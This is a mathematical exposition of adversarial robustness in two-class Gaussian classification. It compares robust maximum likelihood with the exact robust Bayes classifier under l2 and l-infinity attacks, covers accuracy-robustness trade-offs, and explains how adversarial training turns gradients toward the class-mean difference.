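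Ilyas and colleagues prove the formula in Theorem 2 only for budgets below some ε₀, because for larger budgets they can't exclude other values of λ. In the two-coordinate example, the explicit range in their proof covers only root-mean-square shifts of less than 0.1, well short of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues show that at every budget the solution has λ above the reciprocal of the smallest learned variance. The other values of λ satisfy the adversary's equation but don't maximise the loss, so the formula holds for every row of the table. They also show that the condition number falls steadily towards 1 as the budget grows.

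Ilyas and colleagues first define the average squared length of the shifts as ε², but they set it to ε in the part of Theorem 2's proof that bounds λ. Their bounds imply that 1/λ is roughly proportional to √ε for small budgets. In the exact solution, 1/λ is proportional to the root-mean-square shift, so the two agree only if ε in the bounds is the average squared length.

### Defending a coordinate that was safe

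The learned covariance does not depend on the class means, which also play no part in Theorem 1. This does little harm in the two-coordinate example, where no classifier's robust error at a budget of 0.5 is more than 0.01 percentage points below that of the robust fit. The narrow coordinate's class mean of 0.2 is small compared with the budget, so reducing that coordinate's weight is correct, even though the learner does so because of its low variance.

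For the earlier mean μ = (1, 1) and the same Σ, the narrow coordinate is a reliable signal even under attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the standard classifier has a robust error of about one in five million. The robust fit, trained against an attack of the same nominal size, has the same learned variances as before, 1.46 and 0.31, so it moves weight away from the narrow coordinate. Its robust error is 0.13%, several thousand times higher than the standard classifier's.

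An adversary that attacks the likelihood gains the most in directions where the data vary least, whether or not perturbing the data there could change the predicted label. A learner that defends against this adversary gives up accuracy in those directions, and gains robustness only if the class means along them are also small compared with the perturbation budget.

### When an average budget is good enough

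The relaxed adversary in Theorem 2 can move some points much farther than ε if it moves others less. When ε = 0.5 in the two-coordinate example, it moves about a third of the points by more than 0.5. It moves a point two standard deviations from the mean in the narrow coordinate by more than 0.9.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the relaxed problem becomes the original one in high dimensions. The squared length of a shift is a sum of d random terms, one for each direction. By a standard result on sums of squared Gaussians, this sum stays close to its average when d is large. They conclude that every shift then has a length of almost exactly ε.

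A sum of many terms stays close to its average only if no small group of terms dominates it. Let pᵢ be the share of the average squared length of the adversary's perturbation that comes from direction i. The standard deviation of the squared length, relative to its average, is √(2Σpᵢ²). With 10,000 equal shares, this ratio is 1.4%, and the argument works. In the two-coordinate example, the narrow coordinate has an 83% share and the ratio is 119%, so the argument fails.

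For a small budget, each direction's average share of the squared budget is proportional to 1/σᵢ², so low-variance directions can take a large share. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, one with variance 0.0001 and the rest with variance 1. An adversary whose budget is well below 0.01, the standard deviation in the narrow direction, uses on average half of its squared budget there. The squared length of the loss gradient then has a standard deviation of about 71% of its mean. Adding dimensions reduces this variation only if the narrow direction doesn't get narrower at the same time.

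The approximation is better in less extreme cases. If the narrow variance is 0.01, its share at small budgets is only 1% and the squared length varies by about 2%. A larger budget also improves the approximation, because once the learner has widened its fit in a narrow direction, further shifts there gain the adversary less. With the variance of 0.0001 and a budget of 0.5, the narrow direction's share falls to about 2%. So the claim of exactness in high dimensions needs a condition on the variances and the budget, which Ilyas and colleagues don't state. The approximation is least reliable when the budget is small and a few directions have much lower variance than the rest, which is also when the standard classifier depends most on a few fragile coordinates.

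### Robust training as a prior

Ilyas and colleagues suggest thinking of robust training as a way to impose a prior on the features a classifier learns, rather than as a way to classify better. The prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, that ℓ2 distance is the right measure of the difference between inputs, which would make all directions equally variable. The learned covariance is a compromise between that assumption and the true Σ, and the budget determines how much weight each gets.

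In this setting the prior can only lower clean accuracy, because a learner with unlimited data would otherwise find the most accurate rule. Nguyen and colleagues show why this may not hold with limited data. A covariance matrix computed from a sample tends to overstate the largest variances and understate the smallest, and raising the small ones partly corrects this. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse, but their estimator still works.

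The theorems assume unlimited data and a correctly specified model, which also limits what they imply about neural networks. Ilyas and colleagues state that the vulnerability of the standard fit depends entirely on the data distribution. That is true of the Gaussian model, where every learner with enough data arrives at Fisher's rule. In their later responses, Engstrom and colleagues said they do not claim the same for networks. They wrote that adversarial examples can also come from overfitting a limited sample, and that some architectures may be unable to learn the non-robust features in a data set. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Ilyas and colleagues' paper, called the Gaussian setting "particular (and very simple)" and asked how far its results generalise.

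Whether accuracy and robustness conflict also depends on the setting. Two Gaussian clouds always overlap and the most accurate rule is unique, so any change to that rule lowers clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar two-dimensional problem in which the classes don't overlap and many classifiers make no errors. Standard training with any of the usual losses produces a perfectly accurate classifier that uses both coordinates and is easy to attack. Robust training produces one that uses only the first coordinate, even though the second also helps to predict the label, and this classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robust training doesn't reduce accuracy here because it only has to choose among equally accurate classifiers.

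## The exact best classifiers under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attack

Robust maximum likelihood fits a density that is robust to attack, and any robustness of the resulting classifier is a side effect. When μ and Σ are known, we can instead look directly for the rule with the lowest robust error, called the robust Bayes classifier. This problem has an exact solution in the two-class Gaussian model, and the solution is a short formula for the most common attacks.

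### Shifting the class means

An adversary who subtracts a fixed vector z from every point of class +1 and adds it to every point of class −1 moves the class means from ±μ to ±(μ − z). Let z be the shift within the budget that brings the two means closest together in Mahalanobis distance, so that it minimises

(μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the best classifier of any kind, linear or not, is then the sign of x·w, where

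w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and robust error = Φ( −√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) ).

This is Fisher's rule for the shifted classes. The theorem, given here in Dan and colleagues' simplified form, holds for every closed, convex set of perturbations that is symmetric about the origin, including the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls.

No classifier can do better, because an adversary can always use the shift by z. This turns the problem into ordinary classification of two Gaussians with means ±(μ − z). The formula gives the lowest possible error on that problem, and the error under the worst-case attack is at least as high.

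The linear rule reaches this bound because the shift by z is the worst attack on w. The gradient of (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) with respect to z is −2w. If some other permitted perturbation z′ had a larger w·z′, then moving z slightly toward z′ would bring the means closer together, and z would not be the minimiser. So w·z equals ε‖w‖*, the largest value any permitted perturbation can reach. The mean margin after the attack, w·μ − ε‖w‖*, therefore equals w·(μ − z), which is (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). The variance of the margin, wᵀΣw, has the same value, so dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the square root in the formula.

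Bhagoji and colleagues derived the bound differently, by pairing points from the two classes. If the adversary can turn a point from each class into the same input, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Pairing as many such points as possible gives a lower bound on the error. For Gaussians, the best pairing comes from shifting both classes by z and pairing the points that then coincide.

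The theorem is less obvious than its short proof makes it look. Without an adversary, the best label for a point depends only on how probable the point is under each class. Under attack, a point's label also affects the error on its neighbours, so we can't choose labels one point at a time. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* illustrates this with three Gaussian classes on a line, where the most robust rule may never predict the middle class. The shifting argument also fails there, because the adversary gains by pushing points of the middle class in both directions, while a single shift moves them only one way. With three equally common classes of variance 1 at −1, 0 and 1, and a budget of 0.3, the best lower bound on robust error that shifting the class means can prove is about 49%. The best rule that divides the line into three intervals, or drops the middle one,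 has a robust error of about 56%.

Two formulas in the original papers contain slips. Dan and colleagues write Fisher's rule as the sign of μ·x, which is right when all the variances are equal but not for a general Σ. Their theorem is correct and gives the right rule at a budget of zero. In the proof by Bhagoji and colleagues, the weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹(z − μ), which has the wrong sign and would swap the two labels.

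### The shifted distance as a measure of difficulty

Dan and colleagues call the Mahalanobis distance between the shifted means, 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)), the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. It determines the lowest robust error, just as the distance between the original means, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, determines the lowest clean error. The two equally easy problems from the first section both have an ordinary ratio of 12, but the adversarial ratio is 0 when the mean is spread evenly over all d coordinates and 12 − 12/√d when it lies entirely in one coordinate.

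The best rule's score, the number of standard deviations by which its average margin stays positive under attack, is half this ratio. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the score is a convex function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget lowers it by no more than the one before. If the adversary's norm matches the Mahalanobis distance, the score falls linearly. In the two-coordinate example with an ℓ2 adversary, it falls steeply at first, from 2.83 to 2.23 over the first 0.1 of budget. Between budgets of 0.5 and 1, each additional 0.1 lowers it by only about 0.10. The adversary initially uses most of its budget on the narrow coordinate, and once the signal there is gone, it has to attack the wide one.

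### The ℓ2 rule: a constant added to every variance

For an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ, the best shift uses the whole budget, and the gradient −2w must point directly against z. Otherwise the adversary could slide z along the surface of the ball and bring the means closer together. So z = cw for some positive number c. Substituting this into w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) gives Σw + cw = μ, and therefore

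w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, with c‖w‖₂ = ε.

The second equation sets the length of the shift z to ε, which determines c. The best ℓ2 rule is thus Fisher's rule with ridge regularisation. It adds exactly the same constant c to every variance, which robust maximum likelihood does only approximately. Along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, the weight is μᵢ/(σᵢ² + c), which no longer grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

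The same formula implies that the adversary removes a share c/(σᵢ² + c) of the class mean along each eigenvector. At a budget of 0.5 in the two-coordinate example, c is about 0.30, so the adversary removes 97% of the mean in the narrow coordinate and 23% in the wide one. The robust classifier has weights of about (1.54, 0.65), compared with (2, 20) for the standard classifier. The robust classifier's error is 6.2% under attack and 1.9% on clean data.

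As the budget approaches the length of μ, c grows without limit and the rule's direction approaches that of the class-mean difference. This ridge constant shrinks the narrow coordinate's weight but never makes it zero.

### The ℓ∞ rule: small means disappear

If Σ is diagonal, the quantity an ℓ∞ adversary wants to minimise is a sum with one term per coordinate, (μᵢ − zᵢ)²/σᵢ², and it can deal with each term separately. If |μᵢ| is at most ε, it sets zᵢ = μᵢ and the term vanishes. If |μᵢ| is larger, it moves the mean toward zero by the full ε. The best rule is therefore

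wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0) / σᵢ².

The numerator applies soft-thresholding, which moves every value toward zero by the same amount and stops at zero. A coordinate whose class mean lies within the attack budget gets no weight in the best classifier, whatever its variance, even if it separates the classes by a hundred standard deviations.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 in the two-coordinate example, the best classifier ignores the narrow coordinate because that coordinate's mean, 0.2, is smaller than the budget. The weights are (1.7, 0) and the robust error is Φ(−1.7), about 4.5%, against 31% for the standard classifier. At budgets below 0.2, the narrow coordinate's weight falls linearly as 20 − 100ε. At a budget of 0.1 it is still 10, more than five times the weight of the wide coordinate.

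*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* derives the soft-thresholding rule for equal variances and any class frequencies. Unless μ has a single nonzero coordinate, it compares the rule only with other linear rules. The shifting argument removes that restriction because its lower bound applies to every classifier.

When coordinates are correlated, the best rule under ℓ∞ attack can give weight to a coordinate whose mean is inside the budget, because that coordinate can cancel noise in another. Take two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let μ = (1, 0). The second coordinate has no class signal, but it shares much of the first one's noise, so Fisher's rule subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. This lowers the clean error from 15.9%, using the first coordinate alone, to 4.8%. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.2 can also disturb the second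 coordinate, so the best rule subtracts only about 0.69 times its value. From a budget of about 0.44, the best rule gives the second coordinate no weight.

When Fisher's rule uses a coordinate with mean zero to cancel noise, clean and robust error always conflict. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* shows that they do not conflict under a diagonal covariance if all nonzero means have the same magnitude, at least ε, and extends this condition to a general Σ. Every coordinate that Fisher's rule uses must then have a mean of that shared magnitude, with the same sign as its weight, and every coordinate that the rule ignores must have a mean no larger in magnitude. A mean-zero coordinate that the rule uses cannot meet this condition for any ε > 0.

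### Comparison with robust maximum likelihood

In the two-coordinate example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust maximum likelihood learns variances of 1.46 and 0.31, while the best rule uses 1.30 and 0.31. Robust maximum likelihood gives the narrow coordinate 0.48 times the weight of the wide one, and the best rule gives it 0.42 times. The two rules have almost identical robust errors.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The robust error is almost flat near its minimum, so many different rules would pass the same test. Even dropping the narrow coordinate raises the robust error only from 6.2% to 6.7%.

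The best rule and robust maximum likelihood give different classifiers when a narrow direction has a class mean that is large compared with the attack budget. With μ = (1, 1) and the same Σ and budget, the best rule adds only 0.01 to each variance, giving weights of about (0.99, 50). Its robust error is about one in six million, slightly lower than the standard classifier's. Robust maximum likelihood removes most of the weight on the narrow coordinate, and its robust error is several thousand times higher.

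The two methods differ in how they set the size of the correction. The best rule uses c = ε/‖w‖₂, which depends on the class means. If the means move farther apart while the budget ε stays the same, ‖w‖₂ grows, c shrinks, and the rule approaches Fisher's. Robust maximum likelihood instead uses 1/λ, which does not depend on the class means.

Unlike adversarial training on the likelihood, adversarial training with an ordinary classification loss gives the best rule. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves that, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data with equal variances, equally common classes and unlimited data, minimising the worst-case value of any strictly decreasing loss of the margin, such as the logistic loss, gives the same weights as minimising the robust error. The argument carries over to unequal variances. Among weight vectors with the same margin variance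 wᵀΣw, the attacked margin is normal with a fixed spread, so the average loss and the robust error are both lowest when the mean w·μ − ε‖w‖* is highest. Both objectives therefore have the same optimal direction.

### The price in clean error

The next table lists the best ℓ2 rule for several budgets in the two-coordinate example. The last column gives each rule's error against an adversary with a budget of 0.5, whatever budget the rule was designed for.

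| Design budget | Weights | Clean error | Robust error at design budget | Robust error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 20) | 0.23% | 0.23% | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | (1.98, 10.2) | 0.35% | 1.3% | 35.8% |
| 0.2 | (1.89, 3.03) | 1.1% | 2.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | (1.76, 1.40) | 1.6% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | (1.54, 0.65) | 1.9% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 | (1.02, 0.21) | 2.1% | 15.4% | 6.3% |

Someone who expects an attack of size 0.5 but also cares about clean accuracy can choose any of the first five rows. The rule for a budget of 0.2 has a little over half the clean error of the rule for 0.5, but its robust error is 2.5 points higher. Among linear rules, the only sensible compromises are those that are best for some budget between 0 and 0.5. If we scale w so that the margin has variance 1, the clean score is w·μ and the robust score is w·μ − ε‖w‖*. A weighted average of the two is w·μ − ε′‖w‖* for some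 ε′ between 0 and ε, so the rule that maximises it is the best rule for budget ε′. Designing for a larger budget than the real one, as in the last row, increases both clean and robust error.

When the attack budget ε is small, robustness adds little clean error. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* proves that under an ℓ∞ attack, the best robust classifier's clean error exceeds the standard classifier's by at most a constant times ε², for budgets up to a threshold that depends on μ and Σ. The standard classifier minimizes clean error, so turning w by a small angle raises that error only in proportion to the square of the angle, and the angle is roughly proportional to ε. When Σ is diagonal and every class mean is at least as large as the budget, the increase is also bounded below by a constant times ε².

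The bound covers budgets up to about 0.18 in the two-coordinate example. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 raises the best rule's clean error from 0.234% to 0.252%, and a budget of 0.1 raises it to 0.345%. Switching from the standard classifier to the best rule also has a small benefit at this scale, lowering robust error from 0.74% to 0.69% at a budget of 0.05.

Once the ℓ∞ budget reaches 0.2, the best rule uses only the wide coordinate, and its clean error stays at 2.3% until the budget reaches 2, when no rule works. The best rule therefore loses at most the clean accuracy that the narrow coordinate contributed. The standard classifier's error under attack, however, keeps rising with the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, it gets 86% of points wrong, while the rule that ignores the narrow coordinate gets 6.7% wrong.

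All these increases in error occur even though the learner knows μ and Σ exactly. Dan and colleagues show that estimating the rule from n samples adds further error, which shrinks in proportion to d/n.

### Unequal class frequencies

Even if the variance is the same in every direction, there is a trade-off when one class is more common than the other. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* uses the same shifting argument to show that the best ℓ∞ rule keeps the weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and only adds the offset ln(π₊/π₋)/2. The attack shrinks the weights but doesn't change the offset, so the class frequencies have more influence on the prediction and the boundary moves toward the rarer class.

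*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* derives the best robust classifier under ℓ2 attack for equal variances. When the classes are equally common, the standard classifier is also the best robust rule at every budget below the length of μ. When they are not, the two rules share a direction but have different thresholds. In the paper's example, μ has length 1, the variance is 1, class +1 makes up 20% of the data and the budget is 0.5. Measured along μ, the standard classifier's boundary is at 0.69 and the best robust rule's is at 1.39, beyond the rarer class's mean. Switching to the robust rule raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. Under this attack, the standard classifier does worse than always predicting the common class, which has an error of 20%.

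The same paper extends the ℓ2 result to unequal variances, but only when μ lies in the eigenspace with the smallest variance. The shifting argument does not need this restriction. The paper's threshold also mistakenly multiplies the offset by the square root of the smallest variance instead of the variance itself, which matters only for unequal classes.

Without an adversary, classification is hardest when the classes are equally common, because guessing the common class becomes a better strategy as the split becomes more uneven. For the best robust rule, however, the clean error can rise as the split moves away from even. Consider a single coordinate with means ±1, variance 1 and a budget of 0.7. When the split changes from 50:50 to 30:70, the standard classifier's clean error falls from 15.9% to 13.9%, while the best robust rule's clean error rises from 15.9% to 20.3%. *The Interplay between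 Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* gives the exact condition for this reversal. When Σ is diagonal and the class mean has the same magnitude in every coordinate, a budget larger than half that magnitude is enough. The robust rule misclassifies much of the rarer class to protect the common one, and while the rarer class is still a large part of the data, this adds more errors than the imbalance removes.

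### How close trained networks come to the limit

The argument that pairs up points from the two classes doesn't require Gaussian data, so Bhagoji and colleagues also applied it to images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Two images from different classes are confusable if they lie within 2ε of each other, because the adversary can then move both to the midpoint. The largest possible matching of confusable images gives a lower bound on the error of any classifier on that sample.

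Adversarially trained networks did worse than this bound, and the gap widened as the ℓ2 budget grew. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the widest gap, even though its images were so far apart that only a much larger budget could have reduced a classifier to guessing.

On this evidence, much of the robust error of real networks is not due to overlap between the classes. The bound is probably too optimistic, though, because it covers only the sampled images, and a larger sample would contain closer pairs and so more unavoidable mistakes. A classifier could also reach the bound by fitting those 4,000 images individually, without being robust on new ones. In the Gaussian model, the bound applies to the whole distribution, and a linear rule achieves it.

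## Why adversarial training turns the gradient toward the class-mean difference

Under an ℓ2 attack, robust maximum likelihood and the robust Bayes classifier both put less weight on low-variance directions. A linear classifier's input gradient is its weight vector, so the gradient turns too. In the two-coordinate example, it turns toward μ, the direction that joins the class means. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the gradients of image networks look more meaningful to people after adversarial training, and Ilyas and colleagues offered this turn toward μ as a model of that pattern.

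### Theorem 3: the worst case over all class means

Let f be any increasing function of the standard score x·Σ⁻¹μ, such as the score itself or the predicted probability of the label +1. Let f_r be any increasing function of the robust score x·Σ_r⁻¹μ, where Σ_r is the covariance that robust maximum likelihood learns. The gradient of such a function may be longer at some inputs than at others, but its direction is the same everywhere. Theorem 3 compares the smallest cosine that each gradient can make with μ:

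min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f_r) > min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f).

The smallest cosine on each side is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the condition number of that side's covariance. Ilyas and colleagues cite this result as folklore, and Rao (2007), in *Antieigenvalues and Antisingularvalues of a Matrix and Applications to Problems in Statistics*, derives it from Kantorovich's inequality.

A short proof starts by writing aᵢ = 1/σᵢ² for the factor that multiplies μᵢ, and pᵢ = μᵢ²/‖μ‖₂² for the share of μ's squared length along the i-th eigenvector. The cosine between μ and Σ⁻¹μ is then A₁/√A₂, where A₁ = Σpᵢaᵢ and A₂ = Σpᵢaᵢ². If m and M are the smallest and largest of the aᵢ, the product (aᵢ − m)(M − aᵢ) is never negative, so aᵢ² + mM ≤ (m + M)aᵢ. Averaging over the directions gives

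A₂ + mM ≤ (m + M)A₁.

The left side is at least 2√(mM·A₂), because a sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Dividing by (m + M)√A₂ gives A₁/√A₂ ≥ 2√(mM)/(m + M), which is 2√κ/(1 + κ).

The largest angle between the gradient and μ is 37° at κ = 4, 78.6° at κ = 100, and 88.9° at κ = 10,000.

Rao also gives the vectors that attain the bound. For Σ⁻¹, his formula gives a worst μ that lies in the plane of the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest variances, with components proportional to the two standard deviations. Following Gustafson, he calls it an antieigenvector, meaning a vector that the matrix turns through the largest angle.

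The two-coordinate example attains this worst case. Its standard deviations are 1 and 0.1 and its class means are 2 and 0.2, so each mean is twice its standard deviation. The cosine between the gradient and μ is 20/101 ≈ 0.198, an angle of 78.6°. The narrow coordinate accounts for 1% of the squared length of μ and 99% of the squared length of the gradient. For a given condition number, the gradient is least aligned with μ when the widest and narrowest directions are equally informative and no other direction is informative.

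Robust training lowers κ, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, because it increases small variances by a larger factor than large ones. The learned standard deviation is ½(√s + √(s + 4/λ)), where s is the true variance. Dividing by √s gives the factor by which the standard deviation grows, ½(1 + √(1 + 4/(λs))), which is larger when s is smaller. In the example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduces κ from 100 to 4.8, and the worst possible angle from 78.6° to 40.7°. The inequality in the theorem is strict for any positive budget unless all the variances are equal, in which case both sides equal 1.

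Ilyas and colleagues give a longer argument, which uses a lemma that the condition number of a sum of two matrices is at most the larger of their two condition numbers. The lemma is correct, but the end of its printed proof wrongly labels as false an inequality that follows from the assumptions.

### What a worst-case comparison leaves open

The two minima in Theorem 3 occur at different class means. The worst μ for the standard classifier has components in the ratio 1 to 0.1, while the worst μ for the robust fit at a budget of 0.5 has them in the ratio 1.21 to 0.55, the learned standard deviations. A data set has only one μ, and the theorem doesn't imply that adversarial training brings the classifier's gradient closer to that μ.

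A lower condition number doesn't guarantee that the gradient turns toward μ either. Suppose a training method changed the variances from (1, 1, 0.01) to (1, 0.1, 0.05). The condition number would fall from 100 to 20, but for μ = (1, 1, 0) the gradient would go from perfect alignment with μ to an angle of 39°. Robust maximum likelihood never changes variances in this way, because it keeps equal variances equal. Ruling out every such case, though, requires an argument that works for a fixed μ.

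### Alignment for every class mean

The argument is simplest for the robust Bayes classifier, whose weights under an ℓ2 attack are w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, with a constant c that the budget determines. Redefine aᵢ as 1/(σᵢ² + c), and let S_k be the sum of μᵢ²aᵢᵏ over all directions. Then

cos²(μ, w) = S₁² / (S₀S₂).

As c grows, each aᵢ falls at the rate aᵢ². So S₁ falls at the rate S₂, S₂ falls at the rate 2S₃, and S₀ = ‖μ‖₂² stays fixed. The logarithm of cos² therefore changes at the rate

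2(S₁S₃ − S₂²) / (S₁S₂).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors with entries μᵢ√aᵢ and μᵢaᵢ√aᵢ, gives S₂² ≤ S₁S₃. The rate is therefore never negative, so for any μ, the gradient never turns away from μ as c grows.

The rate is zero only if aᵢ takes the same value in every direction where μ has a component, which means μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ. The gradient is then parallel to μ at every budget, including zero.

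A larger budget means a larger c. The adversary's shift has squared length Σμᵢ²(c/(σᵢ² + c))², and each term rises with c, from 0 toward μᵢ². Each budget below ‖μ‖₂ therefore corresponds to exactly one c, as Kumano states in the lemma that gives the rule. By the same lemma, if μ has components in two or more eigenspaces, the gradient isn't exactly parallel to μ at any budget below ‖μ‖₂. If r is the number of those eigenspaces, w is a combination of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(r−1)μ, and no shorter list of these vectors is enough. The gradient becomes parallel to μ only in the limit as the budget approaches ‖μ‖₂.

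Ilyas and colleagues analyse only the worst case, but their robust fit improves or preserves the alignment for every μ. If we replace aᵢ with one over the learned variance, the derivative of log cos² with respect to 1/λ is twice the difference between two weighted averages. Both are averages of the proportional rate at which each learned variance grows with 1/λ, the first with weights μᵢ²aᵢ² and the second with weights μᵢ²aᵢ. The first gives relatively more weight to low-variance directions, where the learned variance grows fastest in proportion, so it is at least as large as the second and the alignment never decreases as 1/λ grows.

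The next table follows the angle between the gradient and μ in the two-coordinate example, for which ‖μ‖₂ is about 2.01.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Robust maximum likelihood | Robust Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6° | 78.6° |
| 0.1 | 63.6° | 73.3° |
| 0.2 | 46.6° | 52.3° |
| 0.3 | 33.7° | 32.6° |
| 0.5 | 19.7° | 17.1° |
| 1 | 8.8° | 5.7° |
| 1.9 | 4.3° | 0.3° |

Most of the gradient's turn happens before the budget reaches 0.5, while the adversary is still cancelling the signal in the low-variance coordinate. At small budgets, robust maximum likelihood turns the gradient further than the robust Bayes classifier does, because it raises a small variance regardless of the class mean in that coordinate. When the budget is near ‖μ‖₂, the robust Bayes classifier approaches full alignment with the class-mean difference, while robust maximum likelihood is still 4° away and would need an unlimited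 budget to align fully.

### Better alignment with worse robustness

It is tempting to read the angle as a measure of robustness, but the two can move in opposite directions. Take μ = (1, 1) with the same Σ, the case in which the narrow coordinate remains a strong signal under attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Rule | Angle to μ | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 44.4° | about 1 in 5 million |
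| Robust Bayes classifier | 43.9° | about 1 in 6 million |
| Robust maximum likelihood | 33.1° | 0.13% |
| w = μ | 0° | 9.9% |

The best rule hardly turns at all, and the two rules that turn further do far worse under attack.

Full alignment also reduces clean accuracy, by an amount that the Kantorovich inequality limits. The rule w = μ scores at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) times as high as the standard classifier, where the score is the number of standard deviations between a classifier's average margin and zero. The bound is exact when μ has equal components in the widest and narrowest directions, as it does here, so the score drops from 10.05 to 1.99. Rao uses the same inequality to bound the precision that a least-squares estimate can lose by ignoring the covariance of its errors.

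### Other norms turn the gradient elsewhere

Under an ℓ∞ attack with a diagonal Σ, the best rule soft-thresholds the class means and then divides by the variances. This procedure does not favour the direction of μ. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient turns toward μ as the attack budget grows, lines up with it at a budget of about 0.198, and then passes it. At budgets of 0.2 and above, the gradient points along the high-variance coordinate, 5.7° from μ. This angle is small only because μ lies close to that axis.

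When μ = (1, 1), the standard classifier is also optimal against ℓ∞ perturbations for every budget below 1, so ℓ∞ adversarial training leaves the gradient 44.4° from μ. Training with an ℓ2 budget close to ‖μ‖₂ would nearly align the gradient with μ.

An ℓ∞ attack can also turn the gradient away from μ. Suppose all variances are 1, one coordinate has a class mean of 1, and a hundred others have a class mean of 0.2. The standard classifier's gradient is parallel to μ. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the classifier with the lowest robust error uses only the strong coordinate, so its gradient makes an angle of 63° with μ. Its robust error is 21%, compared with 36% for the standard classifier. The gradient turned away from μ for the same reason in the weak-coordinates model of Tsipras and colleagues.

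If a single coordinate has the largest class mean, the gradient aligns with that coordinate's axis as the budget approaches ‖μ‖∞. Its cosine with μ is then ‖μ‖∞/‖μ‖₂, which can be almost as small as 1/√d when the other means are nearly as large.

Results outside this model also support the view that ℓ∞ training tends to concentrate weight on a few coordinates. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that training against ℓ∞ attacks yields sparse solutions in regression. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) analyses the expected gradient-descent steps of single-layer classifiers and finds that ℓ∞ training tends to push the weights of weak features close to zero.

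Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study a variant of adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer, in which the budget shrinks to zero as the data and the network grow. Among the most accurate classifiers, the procedure selects one for which the average dual norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity is small. For an ℓ∞ adversary the dual norm is ℓ1, and keeping it small favours gradients with few large entries. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, gradients became sparser as the ℓ∞ budget grew, but ℓ2 adversarial training did not increase sparsity.

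Their theorem is about choosing among equally accurate classifiers, but the two-class Gaussian model has only one most accurate classifier. A vanishingly small budget therefore leaves the gradient in the example at 78.6°, and only a budget of noticeable size turns it.

### The rule for any norm

The robust-error formula determines the gradient's final direction. Under attack, a rule does better than chance only if w·μ/‖w‖* exceeds the budget ε. This ratio is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, measured in the adversary's norm, and its largest possible value is the length of μ in that norm. As ε approaches that length, only rules that nearly maximise the ratio still do better than chance. In that limit, the covariance affects only the choice among directions that tie for the largest ratio.

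For an ℓ2 adversary, the direction that maximises the ratio is μ. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the best directions are the axes of the coordinates with the largest class means. An ℓ1 adversary is limited in the sum of its absolute changes, so it can use its whole budget on one coordinate. The best weights against it are equal in size, and each has the sign of its class mean. In the two-coordinate example, the best rule against the ℓ1 adversary is w = (1, 1) at every budget from 0.18 to 2.2, and its gradient stays 39° from μ.

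The theorem that Dan and colleagues restate covers any such norm, including ones that weigh directions unequally. Suppose the budget limits √(δᵀAδ) for some positive definite matrix A. The same steps that led to the ridge formula then give w = (Σ + cA⁻¹)⁻¹μ, which turns from the direction of Σ⁻¹μ toward that of Aμ as the budget grows. Setting A = I gives the ℓ2 rule, whose gradient turns toward μ. If instead A = Σ⁻¹, so that distance is scaled by the data's covariance, w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ at every budget and the gradient's direction stays the same.

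## Adversarial training as a norm penalty that depends on the data

A training algorithm has no access to μ or Σ. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss using only labelled examples, so the shift away from low-variance directions must come from the term that adversarial training adds to that loss. For a linear classifier, this term is a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, and its strength depends on how close the training points lie to the decision boundary.

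### The worst case in closed form

Let g be a loss that decreases as the margin y(w·x) grows, such as the logistic loss g(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The adversary can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖*, and the loss is highest where the margin is lowest, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g( y w·(x + δ) ) = g( y w·x − ε‖w‖* ).

The learner can therefore minimise the right-hand side directly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for every convex loss, decreasing or not. The worst perturbation always moves w·x by the full ε‖w‖*, in one direction or the other.

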